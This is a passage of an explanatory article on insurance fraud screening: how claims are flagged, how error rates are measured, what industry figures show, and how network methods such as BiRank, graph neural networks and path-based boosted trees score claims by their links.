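# AI Fraud Detection in Insurance: Linked Data, Fairness and the Right to Appeal

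## What is an insurance fraud screen, and what happens to a flagged claim?

Insurance fraud is deliberate deception to obtain money or cover that an insurer does not owe. Insurers run claims and applications through a fraud screen, which is software that scores each case for likely fraud and flags some for closer examination. A flag is not a finding that anyone lied. Some screens use only the claim itself, while others also use a person's recorded links to other people, addresses, garages and past claims. Any practical screen will flag some honest claims, and the claimant can lose time and money during the scrutiny that follows, even when the insurer pays in full.

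### Who commits insurance fraud, and how

*Insurance Fraud* (2026), a guide from the US state regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), separates hard fraud from soft fraud. Hard fraud means deliberately destroying property to collect on the policy, though people in the industry usually also count staged crashes and invented thefts. Soft fraud, which is more common, means inflating a genuine claim or lying on an application to get a lower premium.

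British figures show a similar balance. The Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body, counted 93,900 detected fraudulent claims in 2025. Exaggerated losses were the largest category, with 26,900 claims, according to Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*. There were about 5,600 contrived incidents, in which someone stages or invents the loss, up 30% in a year.

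Intent is also hardest to judge when a claim is exaggerated. A householder who claims £900 for a four-year-old television may be lying, guessing, or quoting the price of a new one. In *The changing face of insurance fraudsters*, Worsfold (2026) describes how insurers are finding it harder to tell deliberate deception from opportunism and financial hardship.

Application fraud happens before any claim. A parent might register as the main driver of a car that a teenage son drives every day, to get a lower premium. Insurers stopped an estimated 684,800 fraudulent applications in 2024, several times the number of fraudulent claims, according to *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion* from the ABI, the insurers' trade body.

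Garages, clinics, car-hire firms and lawyers can also deceive insurers by billing for work that nobody did or needed. Aviva (2026), one of Britain's largest insurers, reports a growing role for "professional enablers" who get involved in claims and inflate the cost, including a small number of loss assessors (people whom policyholders hire to prepare a claim). The policyholder may not know about it. Policyholders can also be victims. In ghost broking, a fraudster sells invalid or doctored policies, typically to young drivers, who then drive uninsured without knowing it. NAIC lists agents who pocket premiums and sham companies that never intend to pay. A claims screen looks for deception of the insurer, so it does not cover misconduct by insurers themselves.

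### The path of one motor claim

Suppose a driver reports that another car hit hers from behind at a junction the evening before. She gives the time and place, names the other driver and her own passenger, uploads four photographs and mentions that her neck hurts. Procedures differ between insurers and countries, but the next steps are broadly similar.

Software first compares her report with the insurer's records. It checks whether the policy covered this car and this driver on that date, how long before the crash she bought the policy, whether she has claimed before, and whether the damage in the photographs fits a rear impact. The insurer may also search databases it shares with competitors, including fraud registers, which list people whom insurers have recorded as committing or attempting fraud. If the screen uses a claims network, it also checks whether the other driver, the garage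 or either address appears in earlier suspect claims.

The screen then turns the answers into a score. In a rule-based screen, experts decide in advance which details are warning signs. A claim made within weeks of buying the policy might add ten points, and a missing police report might add five. A predictive model instead uses past claims to estimate how often a similar combination of details ended in a fraud finding. According to NAIC, insurers are relying less on rules and red flags and more on predictive models, link analysis and AI.

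A score affects a claim only once the insurer sets a threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, the threshold is 70, and this claim scores 78 because the driver bought her policy nineteen days earlier and her passenger has made two recent injury claims. At 69, the insurer might have paid within days. Insurers set the threshold partly based on staffing, because a lower one catches more fraud but also flags more honest people and can leave investigators with more files than they can read.

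A claims handler often reviews the flagged file first. The handler can release the claim if there is an innocent explanation, for example that she bought the policy nineteen days ago because she bought the car that day. Otherwise it goes to the special investigation unit, the insurer's team that investigates suspected fraud. Investigators may inspect the car, look for camera footage, ask for purchase papers, repair invoices and medical records, and interview the driver and her passenger separately. Many US policies require the policyholder to cooperate and, on request, to answer questions under oath, and refusing can itself put the claim at risk.

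The insurer may then pay the claim in full, pay less, refuse it, or refuse it and end the policy. It can pay less without accusing anyone of fraud, for instance because its engineer thinks that some of the damage is older than the crash. Aviva says that it rejects the entire claim once it uncovers fraud, even when most of the loss was real. The UK's Insurance Act 2015 permits this, and also lets the insurer treat the policy as terminated from the date of the fraudulent act. If the customer lied in the application, the insurer may be able to treat the policy as though it had never existed.

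### Flag, suspicion, finding and verdict

Insurers' press releases often use "suspected" and "fraudulent" almost interchangeably, but the two labels can be based on very different evidence and have very different consequences for the policyholder.

A flag is based on a score. It may delay the driver's claim by a few days, and she may never learn of it. The claim becomes suspicious when a person has read the file and still has doubts. The driver then faces weeks or months of waiting, requests for paperwork and perhaps an interview, possibly while paying for a replacement car herself. Many US states also require insurers to report suspected fraud to a state agency or to prosecutors, so an insurer may have to report her claim before anyone has established that it is fraudulent.

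An insurer's finding of fraud is a private company's conclusion about its own customer, which no judge has tested. The customer can still lose her claim and her cover, and her name can be put on a fraud register. She may also struggle to buy another policy, since insurers commonly ask applicants whether a previous insurer has cancelled one. In court, a finding of fraud requires evidence that the other side can contest. In a civil case, the insurer must show that fraud is more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and can lead to prison.

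Few suspicions of insurance fraud reach prosecutors. *Misinformation About Insurance Fraud* (Feinman, 2024) gives the 2022 figures for the Massachusetts Insurance Fraud Bureau, to which insurers must report any transaction they have reason to believe may be fraudulent. The bureau received 3,513 referrals from insurers, accepted 1,514 (43%) for further investigation and declined 1,993. It sent 160 cases to prosecutors, about one for every 22 referrals. Feinman, a Rutgers law professor and long-standing critic of insurers' claims practices, grants that some of the dropped cases may have been frauds that nobody could prove. The figures therefore show that a referral is weak evidence against any one policyholder, though they don't show that those whose cases were dropped were honest. California's insurance code, as published by FindLaw, allows for the same problem by requiring the state's fraud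 division to report how many cases it rejected for insufficient evidence.

The distinction between suspected and proven fraud matters when reading official totals. New York's insurers reported 43,811 incidents of suspected motor insurance fraud in 2025, up from 24,238 in 2020, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Enforcers Learn Best Practices for Battling Auto Insurance Fraud* (2026). More fraud could explain this 81% rise, but so could more sensitive screens or a greater willingness to report, and 2020 was an unusually quiet year on the roads. Convictions are far fewer. The North Carolina Department of Insurance (2026) announced 380 arrests by its criminal investigators and 199 convictions for 2025.

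### Measuring a screen's errors

A screen can fail by flagging an honest claim or by missing a fraudulent one. The table shows an invented screen applied to 1,000 claims, of which 20 are fraudulent.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Honest claims | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All claims | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of claims that are fraudulent, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of fraudulent claims that the screen flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The 49 honest claims in the flagged column are false positives. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the screen flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, here 15 of 64, or about 23%.

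People easily confuse the last two measures. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this screen passes 95% of honest customers without flagging them, even though more than three in four of the people it flags are honest. The 49 honest claims it flags are a small part of the 980 honest claims but a large part of the 64 flagged ones. An investigator who opens a flagged file needs to know the precision, which is the probability that the person in the file has done anything wrong.

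### The insurers' case for screening

Insurers argue that fraud raises premiums for everyone and that no human team could check every claim. The main British evidence is the ABI's figures for 2025. Hughes (2026) reported in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts* that the value of detected claims fraud rose by 14% to £1.34 billion, although the number of cases fell by 2.7%. The average fraudulent claim was worth £14,300. Motor insurance accounted for 51,900 of the cases, worth £625 million. Actuarial Post reports that insurers also stopped fraudulent applications worth £1.8 billion, and that the number of those cases rose by 24%.

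Individual companies report a similar pattern, though they do not all count the same thing. Aviva identified more than 18,400 "suspect" claims worth £233 million in 2025, including those at its Direct Line brands. *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) gives Zurich's UK total as 4,359 claims over twelve months. Allianz UK reported more than 34,200 suspected cases and almost £174 million in prevented losses for 2025, but *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud* (Recamara, 2026) describes its savings as covering policies as well as claims. Because of these differences, the figures are not a sound basis for a combined total or a ranking of the companies.

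*Motor Insurance Claims Analysis* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), records over 44 million motor policies sold in 2024, with premiums of more than £20 billion. The motor fraud that insurers detected in 2025 equals roughly 3% of those premiums, or one case for every 850 of those policies. The share of claims that are fraudulent must be higher than one in 850, since most drivers do not claim in a given year.

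Aviva also says its analytics and AI tools help it stop suspicious claims earlier and pay genuine ones faster. This is plausible, and faster payment benefits the large majority of claimants, whom a screen never flags. But neither Aviva's announcement nor the ABI's includes the number of claims that insurers investigated and then cleared. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate the screens' precision or weigh the money saved against the burden on honest claimants.

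The newest concern is fabricated evidence. Faking a photograph of a dented door once took some skill, but an image generator can now do it in seconds. Aviva reports, without giving a count, that a growing number of claims contain AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, where fraudsters use them to invent accident scenes and damage. Executives at an industry conference in Las Vegas in the autumn of 2026 warned that such claims were outpacing insurers' defences, according to Insurance Business' *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (2026).

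In Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study*, a US survey from December 2025 and January 2026, 98% of insurers agreed that AI editing tools were fuelling a rise in fraud with digital media. Among consumers, 55% of Generation Z and 49% of millennials thought it at least somewhat likely that they would bend the rules by slightly altering a photo or document for a claim, compared with 12% of baby boomers. Verisk sells anti-fraud tools, and its survey measured opinions and stated willingness, not fraudulent claims. There is good reason to think that the problem is growing, but these sources do not establish how large it is. Image checks also produce false positives, for example when an honest claimant's phone has automatically sharpened a picture.

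### Detected fraud and estimates of all fraud

The ABI's £1.34 billion covers only the claims that insurers caught and judged to be fraudulent. Such figures can also change, as the ABI first put detected fraud in 2024 at £1.16 billion and later used £1.18 billion for the same year. The head of the City of London Police's insurance fraud department, quoted by Actuarial Post, said the detected cases were probably "just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but detection figures can't show how much fraud goes undetected.

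The most quoted figure in the United States is an estimate that all insurance fraud totals $308.6 billion a year. The Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, an alliance of more than 260 organisations, published it in 2022, and NAIC and North Carolina's regulator still repeat it. CSU System (2023), a Colorado university system's magazine, names Michael Skiba of CSU Global as the researcher behind it. Much of the total falls outside the motor and home claims that people usually associate with this kind of screening. InsuranceNewsNet's *Study finds insurance fraud costs at a record $308.6 billion annually* attributes $74.7 billion to life insurance, $68.7 billion to the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid, and $45 billion to property and casualty insurance, which includes motor and home.

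Feinman traced the $45 billion figure to its source. In the late 1980s, an industry institute interviewed claims adjusters, who thought that fraud made up about 10% of insurers' losses and claims-handling costs. The Coalition's researchers multiplied that 10% by $450.8 billion, the comparable costs at the time of their study, without measuring anything new. For car theft, they counted thefts in general, including those in which the owner was the victim. Both of Feinman's objections are persuasive and leave the $45 billion figure with little value as a measurement, though they do not show that fraud is rare.

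Research by Richard Derrig, who worked for the Massachusetts fraud bureau, points to a much lower number. Feinman reports that Derrig found about 25 suspected frauds for every provable one in ten years of the bureau's cases. At that ratio, even if 10% of claims were suspect, less than half of 1% would be criminal fraud. This figure is better treated as a minimum than as a best guess, because much real fraud, especially soft fraud, leaves no proof.

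The width of this range matters because the base rate of fraud affects how likely a flagged policyholder is to be honest. The invented screen in the table has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 5%. With those rates held fixed, about 63% of flagged claims are fraudulent if the base rate is 10%, but only about 6% are if it is 0.4%. In the second case, about 50 of every 53 flagged policyholders are honest.

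## How does a screen use links between claims, people and firms?

The driver in the rear-end collision scored 78 partly because her passenger had made two recent injury claims. The driver's claim form doesn't mention those claims. The insurer's software found them by searching older files and deciding that three entries referred to the same passenger.

Raising a claim's score because of its links to known or suspected fraud is guilt by association, but there are sensible reasons to do it. Staging a crash usually takes several people, and those who have made money from one may well work together again. Deprez points out in *Social Network Analysis for Insurance Fraud Detection* (2022) that a pattern of links is also harder to disguise than a single claim, because a fraudster would have to change other people's connections as well as his own. However, software can draw links that do not exist,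 and many real links are innocent.

### Record matching

Record matching means deciding whether entries in different files refer to the same person, firm, vehicle or address. This is easy when both entries contain a reliable identifier, such as a number plate, but sometimes an insurer has only names, addresses and dates. One file might contain "J. Okafor, 14 Mill Lane, born 03/05/1988" and another "James Okafor, Flat 2, 14 Mill Ln, born 05/03/1988".

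Matching software typically starts by putting names, addresses and dates into a standard format. It then compares only records that have something in common, such as a postcode, because comparing every pair would take too long. The software gives each pair points for agreement, with more for a shared rare surname than for a shared common one. It merges pairs with high totals, keeps those with low totals apart, and may send the rest to a clerk. The two Okafor entries could easily end up with the clerk, because their birth dates differ but would match if the day and month in one were swapped.

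A missed match treats one person as two, so someone with four suspicious claims may look like two people with two claims each. A false match gives one person another's history. If "J." stands for Joseph, James's cousin in the flat upstairs, merging the entries gives each man the other's claims. In a network, the error also affects other people, since everyone linked to Joseph now appears to be linked to James.

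*Insurance Fraud Detection* (Tumminello, Consiglio and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem on a national scale, in a shared archive run by Italy's insurance supervisor, IVASS. Italian insurers must upload all their motor claims to it, and by January 2018 it held records of about 16 million accidents involving 21.6 million people and companies. The archive checks each new entry against existing ones, but if an operator mistypes the date while updating a claim, the check fails and the archive records the same crash twice. The two drivers then appear to have crashed into each other twice, a coincidence that investigators of staged accidents look for.

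To catch these duplicates, the Italian team looks for pairs of accidents that share unusually many people and unusually many vehicles, and whose dates differ by a single digit. The test requires both because two accidents close together in time that share only people could be a real fraud. The team also removes organisations that have many accidents for ordinary reasons, such as car-hire companies, local councils and public transport authorities. Nearly 90% of the records remain after this cleaning.

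The data that researchers use can still contain odd link counts. In the Allianz motor claims that Deprez studied, one policy had 8,797 links and one car had 2,351. A large company fleet might explain the policy, but the car's count is hard to explain innocently except as a data error, such as a placeholder that staff enter when they don't know the vehicle. Deprez noted that such extreme values might indicate poor data and recommended checking them before using the methods in practice.

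### Building the claims network

Once the records match, the insurer can build a claims network, with claims, people and firms as nodes and the recorded links between them as edges. The most detailed public account is *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020), which used about two million claims that a Belgian insurer received over six years.

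The network joins each claim to its parties, which can be policyholders, brokers, garages or the experts who assess the damage. The "policyholder" group also includes other people involved in a claim, such as a crash victim who has no policy with the company. Every link runs between a claim and a party, and two claims are neighbours if they share at least one party. The network covers fire, liability and work accidents as well as motor insurance, so a suspicious kitchen fire can affect how the insurer scores a later car claim.

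Some parties appear in far more claims than others. The average policyholder appears in about two claims and the average broker in 261, while the busiest expert appears in 125,951. Brokers make up 0.4% of the parties but account for 28% of the links. Deprez found something similar at Allianz, where 962,000 of 994,000 nodes belonged to one connected network, largely because brokers link customers who have never met. In a network like this, almost everyone has some chain of links to a fraudster, so a chain alone is very weak evidence of fraud.

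Even a direct link can be hard to interpret. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues show an excerpt from the real network with a garage that had handled 501 claims. Investigators had labelled six of these fraudulent and four honest, and had not checked the other 491. Six frauds look alarming among ten investigated claims but not among all 501, and the insurer presumably chose those ten because they already looked suspicious.

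Designers also have to decide which relationships should count as close. In Deprez's original data, each claim was linked to a car, each car to a policy and each policy to a broker, so two claims that shared only a broker were six steps apart. Deprez shortened these paths by linking each claim directly to its car, policy and broker. Claims on the same policy still count as closer than claims that share only a broker, because they have both the policy and the broker in common.

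### Whether fraudulent claims cluster

Using links to detect fraud can only work if fraudulent claims are more closely linked to other fraudulent claims than honest claims are. Researchers call this tendency homophily. To test for it, Óskarsdóttir and colleagues looked at pairs of investigated claims that shared two parties. In about 35% of the pairs both claims were fraudulent, in 36% both were honest, and in 29% there was one of each. If the labels had been assigned at random, about half of the pairs would have been mixed. When both shared parties were people rather than firms, both claims were fraudulent in 71% of the pairs.

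The pattern weakened quickly with distance. On average, known frauds made up 0.269% of the claims that shared a party with a fraudulent claim, and 0.154% of those that shared a party with a claim investigators had cleared. (Both figures are low because the insurer formally investigated less than 1% of claims each year.) Among claims one shared party further away, the figures were almost the same, at 0.0894% and 0.0884%. These figures support some suspicion of a claim that shares a party with a fraudulent one, but hardly any of a claim connected to it only through another claim.

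Clustering was stronger at Allianz. Deprez found that on average 7.89% of a fraudulent claim's neighbours were known frauds, compared with 0.42% for an honest claim. *An engine to simulate insurance fraud network data* (Campo and Antonio, 2024) describes a more formal measure, which divides the number of links between fraudulent claims by the number expected if frauds were scattered at random. A result above 1 indicates clustering. In the paper's invented network of seven claims, the result is 2.5. The paper's main contribution is software that generates artificial claims networks, which researchers need because insurers almost never publish real ones.

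Frauds can cluster without a conspiracy. One person who files three false claims through the same broker creates a cluster alone. Investigators' habits could also create one, because the Belgian insurer already had a rule that flagged any claim involving a party to a known fraud. Investigators who focus on claims linked to old frauds will find new ones there and miss those elsewhere. Comparing only investigated claims, as the pair counts do, removes some of this bias, but an investigator who knows about the earlier fraud may still be quicker to find another.

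### BiRank

Network scoring of claims is at least fifteen years old. Šubelj, Furlan and Bajec (2011), in *An expert system for detecting automobile insurance fraud using social network analysis*, built networks from police records of collisions. Their system split the network into tightly linked groups, picked out suspicious groups with the help of an expert, and then repeatedly updated each member's score using its neighbours' scores. Tumminello and colleagues object that police records are a narrow basis, since most claims never involve a police investigation.

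Óskarsdóttir and colleagues use BiRank, a relative of PageRank. PageRank ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. BiRank applies the same idea to networks with two kinds of node, here claims and parties. A claim scores highly if its parties do, and a party scores highly if its claims do.

The calculation starts with a list called the query vector, which contains a 1 for every known fraud and a 0 for every other claim. Claims that investigators have cleared get the same 0 as claims that nobody has checked. Parties get no entry at all, since only a claim can be fraudulent in this model. BiRank then updates all the scores with two equations:

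pⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ cᵢ / (√dᵢ √dⱼ)

cᵢ = α Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼ / (√dᵢ √dⱼ) + (1 − α) cᵢ⁰

Here cᵢ is the score of claim i and pⱼ is the score of party j. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if the party is involved in the claim and 0 if not, dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of links that the claim and the party have, and cᵢ⁰ is the claim's entry in the query vector. A party's new score is the sum of its claims' scores, each divided by the square roots of both link counts. A claim's new score is a similar sum over its parties, multiplied by α, plus a fixed amount if the claim is a known fraud. The software repeats both steps until the scores stop changing.

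The square roots weaken the suspicion that busy parties spread to everyone they deal with. Deprez compares this to friendship, where a criminal's only friend is more likely to be an accomplice than one of his many acquaintances is. A score that travels from one claim to another passes through the party they share, so it is divided by the square root of that party's link count twice, which amounts to dividing by the full count. Suspicion that passes through a garage with 400 claims is therefore a hundred times weaker than through a garage with four.

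The weight α (alpha) sets the balance between the network and the list of known frauds. At 0, only known frauds would have any score. At 1, a claim's score would depend only on its position in the network. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues use 0.85 in their example, which is a common choice.

### A worked example with five claims

Their example network has five claims and four parties. Claim C4 is a known fraud, C2 has been investigated and cleared, and nobody has checked the other three. C4's only party is P3, perhaps a garage, which is also involved in C1, C3 and C5.

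The published procedure starts from random scores, but the starting scores do not affect the final result. The table starts with 1 for C4 and 0 for the rest to make the spread of the scores easier to follow.

| Claim | Parties | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (unchecked) | P1, P2, P3 | 0 | 0.123 | 0.140 | 0.144 |
| C2 (cleared) | P1, P4 | 0 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.089 |
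| C3 (unchecked) | P2, P3 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.132 |
| C4 (known fraud) | P3 | 1 | 0.363 | 0.287 | 0.262 |
| C5 (unchecked) | P3, P4 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.129 | 0.125 |

In the first round, P3 has four links and C4 has one, so P3 receives 1 ÷ (√1 × √4) = 0.5. C1 has three links, so it receives 0.85 × 0.5 ÷ (√3 × √4) = 0.123. C3 and C5 have two links each, so they receive slightly more. C2 shares no party with C4, so it receives nothing yet.

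In the second round, C1 passes some of its new score to P1 and P2, which pass part of it to C2 and C3 and return some to C1. After many rounds, C1's score settles at 0.144. All of this score comes from C4 and passed through P3, because P3 is C4's only link to the rest of the network. If C1 did not share P3 with C4, it would score lower.

C1 scores higher than C3 and C5, although all three share the same party with the fraud. This is because C1 has more parties, and score can return to it through each one. Deprez found the same effect in a four-claim example, where a claim with an additional party scored higher than expected. A pile-up with many drivers and passengers could therefore score higher than a two-car collision that is equally close to a known fraud.

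C2's result is more troubling. Investigators have cleared this claim, and it shares no party with C4, yet it scores 0.089, about a third of the known fraud's score. BiRank cannot record that a claim turned out to be honest, though an insurer can feed that information into a later model, as Óskarsdóttir and colleagues do.

These scores are not probabilities. A score of 0.144 does not mean that C1 has a 14% chance of being fraudulent, and doubling every score would leave the ranking unchanged. To estimate a probability, an insurer has to combine the scores with other information and compare them with the outcomes of past claims.

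### From scores to predictions

Most prediction methods need the same number of columns for every claim, but a claim may have two neighbours or two thousand. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues therefore summarise each claim's surroundings in twelve numbers, seven of which come from the BiRank scores. For C1, these seven include its own score (0.144), the highest score among its parties (0.263) and the highest among its neighbouring claims (0.262). A high maximum indicates at least one fraud nearby, while a high lower quartile indicates several.

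The other five numbers are simple descriptions of the neighbourhood. C1 has three parties and four neighbouring claims, of which 25% are known frauds and 25% are known to be honest. The last number records whether any neighbouring claim is a known fraud, which is true for C1. The model adds these twelve numbers to the usual details, such as the amount claimed, the policyholder's age and how long after the accident the claim arrived.

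Such a model will look better in a test than it could be in practice if the test uses information from after a claim arrived. Deprez gives an example from a first run on the full Allianz network, in which two unlabelled claims scored higher than 55% of the confirmed frauds. Both apparently came from a person who later filed a third claim, which investigators found to be fraudulent. The high scores depended on information that did not exist when the first two claims arrived.

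Óskarsdóttir and colleagues avoided the problem by using only frauds from the first five years in the query vector and predicting the outcomes of claims from the sixth. They combined all the investigated claims from that year with a random sample of about 20,000 claims. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to 70% of these claims and tested it on the other 30%. Because the split was random, the test measures performance on other claims from the same year. Performance a year later could be worse, because fraudsters change their methods.

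| Information used | Area under ROC curve | Area under precision-recall curve | Known frauds found in top 10% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim details only | 0.662 | 0.030 | 21% |
| BiRank scores only | 0.660 | 0.040 | 28% |
| Neighbourhood counts only | 0.719 | 0.048 | 33% |
| Everything | 0.792 | 0.081 | 38% |

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen known fraud a higher score than a randomly chosen other claim, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The area was about 0.66 using claim details alone and 0.79 with the network added. An insurer able to examine only a tenth of these claims would have found 38% of the known frauds with the network, compared with 21% without it.

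The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the screen's average precision, the share of flagged claims that are known frauds, as the insurer lowers the threshold to catch more fraud. Random ranking would score about 0.018, because 1.8% of the claims in the set were known frauds. The full model's 0.081 is more than four times as high, but at that average precision most of the people it flags would not be known fraudsters. The share of known frauds among all claims is lower than 1.8%, since the set contained every investigated claim but only a sample of the rest.

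BiRank alone detected fraud about as well as the ordinary claim details, and the simple neighbourhood counts did better than either. The number of parties in a claim was among the most useful items, and using it involves no guilt by association. Some of the benefit of network data therefore comes from facts an insurer could find in the claim itself.

### Predicting fraud or predicting investigation

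An insurer knows about a fraud only if somebody investigated the claim, so a model that appears to predict fraud may partly be predicting which claims get investigated. To check for this, Óskarsdóttir and colleagues built a second set of models to predict which claims the insurer had investigated. Claim details predicted investigations better (0.691) than known fraud (0.662), while both sets of network features predicted known fraud better than investigations. This is some evidence that the network contains information investigators were not already using.

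The insurer's existing rule, which checks whether any party has a link to a known fraud, helped predict which claims were investigated. It did not significantly help predict which were fraudulent once the model also included the other neighbourhood counts. In the same model, cleared claims nearby raised a claim's predicted chance of fraud almost as much as fraudulent ones did (weights of 0.35 and 0.36). Cleared neighbours should not count against a claim if the model is detecting groups of fraudsters. A plausible explanation is that the model has partly learned to recognise areas of the network that investigators have searched. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues caution that the network features overlap, which makes individual weights hard to interpret, and acknowledge the selection bias.

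Schrijver (2024), in *Evaluating Generalisability, Limitations, and Adaptations in Social Network Analytics-Based Insurance Fraud Detection*, rebuilt the model with real data on motor claims. The study again found clustering, and network features again improved the model. Giving more weight to recent frauds and adding links based on shared resources made little further difference. The Belgian result is therefore less likely to be a fluke, but the doubt about selection remains because other insurers also label only the claims they choose to investigate. The best test would be to investigate a random sample of claims, including some that no screen had flagged.

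### Links that are too frequent to be chance

BiRank requires a list of known frauds, which the Italian archive does not contain. Tumminello and colleagues instead start from the observation that people do not choose whom they crash into. If two people appear together in more accidents than expected by chance, their link deserves attention, even if neither has been suspected before.

Suppose the archive contains N accidents, of which one person appears in nᵢ and another in nⱼ. If the accidents were independent, the probability that the two people share exactly x of them would follow the hypergeometric distribution:

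P(x) = C(nᵢ, x) × C(N − nᵢ, nⱼ − x) / C(N, nⱼ)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The software adds up this probability for the observed number of shared accidents and all higher numbers, and keeps the link only if the total is below about one in ten billion. The researchers set the threshold this low because the archive holds so many people that some pairs will share unusually many accidents by chance.

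One shared accident can never pass this test. Even if two people have had no other accidents, the probability of sharing one is 1 in N, or about one in 16 million, which is far above the threshold. This protects drivers from acquiring a suspicious link to a fraudster simply by being hit by one. Two shared accidents can be enough, since if two people have each had three accidents and share two of them, the probability is about 7 in 100 trillion.

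The method's weakness is that it treats any two people in Italy as equally likely to be involved in the same accident by chance. A married couple who travel in the same car will share accidents for reasons that have nothing to do with fraud. The same applies to a lawyer and a loss adjuster who work in the same town. The researchers do not want to exclude such professionals, because a lawyer or adjuster may connect the members of an organised fraud, much like the "professional enablers" that Aviva describes.

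Tumminello and colleagues deal with the local lawyers and adjusters by asking how far the pool of accidents could shrink before a link stopped being statistically significant. In one example, two people with five and four accidents share three. Their link would remain significant even if the pool were about 1,100 times smaller, roughly the number of accidents in a single small area. Another two people, with 1,230 and 870 accidents, share 25, but their link would stop being significant once the pool was about 70 times smaller, so it is more likely to reflect ordinary work in the same place. This correction does not help the married couple, whose shared accidents would look unusual in a pool of almost any size. The researchers accept that a statistical anomaly is not proof of guilt.

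### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network passes many numbers along each link and learns from past cases how to combine them, whereas BiRank passes a single number according to a fixed rule. Each node starts with a list of its details, such as the amount and reporting delay for a claim. In each round, or layer, every node collects its neighbours' lists and condenses them, for example by averaging. It then uses the learned weights to combine the result with its own list. A final step converts the claim's list into an estimated probability of fraud.

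In the first round, the system updates its list of details about the garage repairing the driver's car with information from all the claims the garage has handled. This might show that the garage's repairs are unusually expensive. In the second round, the system updates the driver's claim using the garage's new list. Her claim now includes information about other customers' repairs, even if no one has ever found fraud at that garage. During training, the system compares its estimates with known outcomes and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. GraphSAGE, a well-known version that Deprez describes, uses a random sample of each node's neighbours, which keeps the work manageable when a node has thousands of them.

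Ant, the Chinese payments group, was an early user of graph learning in insurance. By 2020 it had applied the method to return-freight cover, which refunds the postage when an online shopper returns an item, and had linked accounts that shared devices. Those systems are now mainly of historical interest, and they are a poor guide to motor insurance because they dealt with huge numbers of very small claims.

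Graph neural networks have some drawbacks for insurers. Averaging works for amounts but makes little sense for categories such as the make of a car. Adding more rounds can also make the results worse, because each node's list takes in information from a larger and larger area until the lists all look alike, which is called over-smoothing. Because the lists mix information from many neighbours, it can be hard to tell which link caused a high score.

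### Feeding paths to decision trees

*Inductive Inference of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees on Graphs for Insurance Fraud Detection* (Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues, 2025, later revised) proposes a method called G-GBM, which is meant to avoid these drawbacks. It builds on gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Boosted trees are popular in fraud detection because they handle categories, missing values and rare outcomes well. LightGBM, a widely used version, normally treats each case separately.

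G-GBM gives the trees paths through the network. Suppose a company has two directors, Anna and Bram. Anna has no other positions, while Bram also runs a haulage firm. The software creates one row of data with the details of the company and Anna, and another with the details of the company, Bram and the haulage firm. It leaves blanks where a path ends early. Each row gets a weight, and the weights for one company add up to 1. The trees estimate the probability of fraud for each row, and the company's score is the weighted average of these estimates. If the two rows have equal weight and the estimates are 0.2 and 0.6, the company scores 0.4.

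The researchers tested the method on about three million Belgian companies and company administrators (directors and other officers), using fraud labels from Allianz. They trained it on one period and tested it on the next, which is closer to real use than a random split. The data concern underwriting fraud, in which a firm lies to get cover or a lower premium, so the results are limited evidence of how well the method would detect false claims. The researchers also tested it on a public dataset on possible fraud by healthcare providers. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each method, including three graph neural networks (HinSAGE, HAN and HGT).

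| Method | Companies | Administrators | Healthcare providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, without the network | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| G-GBM | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| HinSAGE | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| HAN | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| HGT | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

The columns are not comparable with each other or with the 0.081 in the Belgian claims study, because this measure depends heavily on how common fraud is in the data. Just over half of the investigated companies were labelled fraudulent, so even a random ranking of them would score about 0.5.

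G-GBM clearly helped only with the administrators. Vandervorst and colleagues convincingly explain that the data on each administrator consisted of little more than an age group and a gender, so information about linked companies added a lot. For companies, the most informative item was their legal form, which LightGBM already had. For healthcare providers, four simple facts, including the number of claims and the average payment, were enough to identify most of the fraud.

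On the healthcare data, G-GBM scored 0.02 lower than LightGBM, although Vandervorst and colleagues argue that in theory it should always do at least as well, since its trees can ignore the network if it does not help. In practice, trees can fit noise in the extra columns as if it were a pattern. The published results have no margins of error, so neither this gap nor the equally small gain for companies deserves much weight.

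More complex methods were not reliably better either. Of the nine results for graph neural networks, only two beat plain LightGBM. HinSAGE took over an hour to train on the company data, compared with 28 seconds for G-GBM and half a second for LightGBM. G-GBM slows down when some nodes have very many links, because the number of paths grows rapidly, and it took about six minutes on the much smaller healthcare network. A motor insurer whose brokers and experts each appear in thousands of claims would probably have the same problem.

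An insurer might still prefer G-GBM to a graph neural network of similar accuracy, because each row describes a specific path. An investigator can trace a high score back to Bram and his haulage firm and check whether the link is real. If the law or the insurer's policy requires an explanation, the investigator can also tell the customer about the link.

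## How often are honest policyholders flagged?

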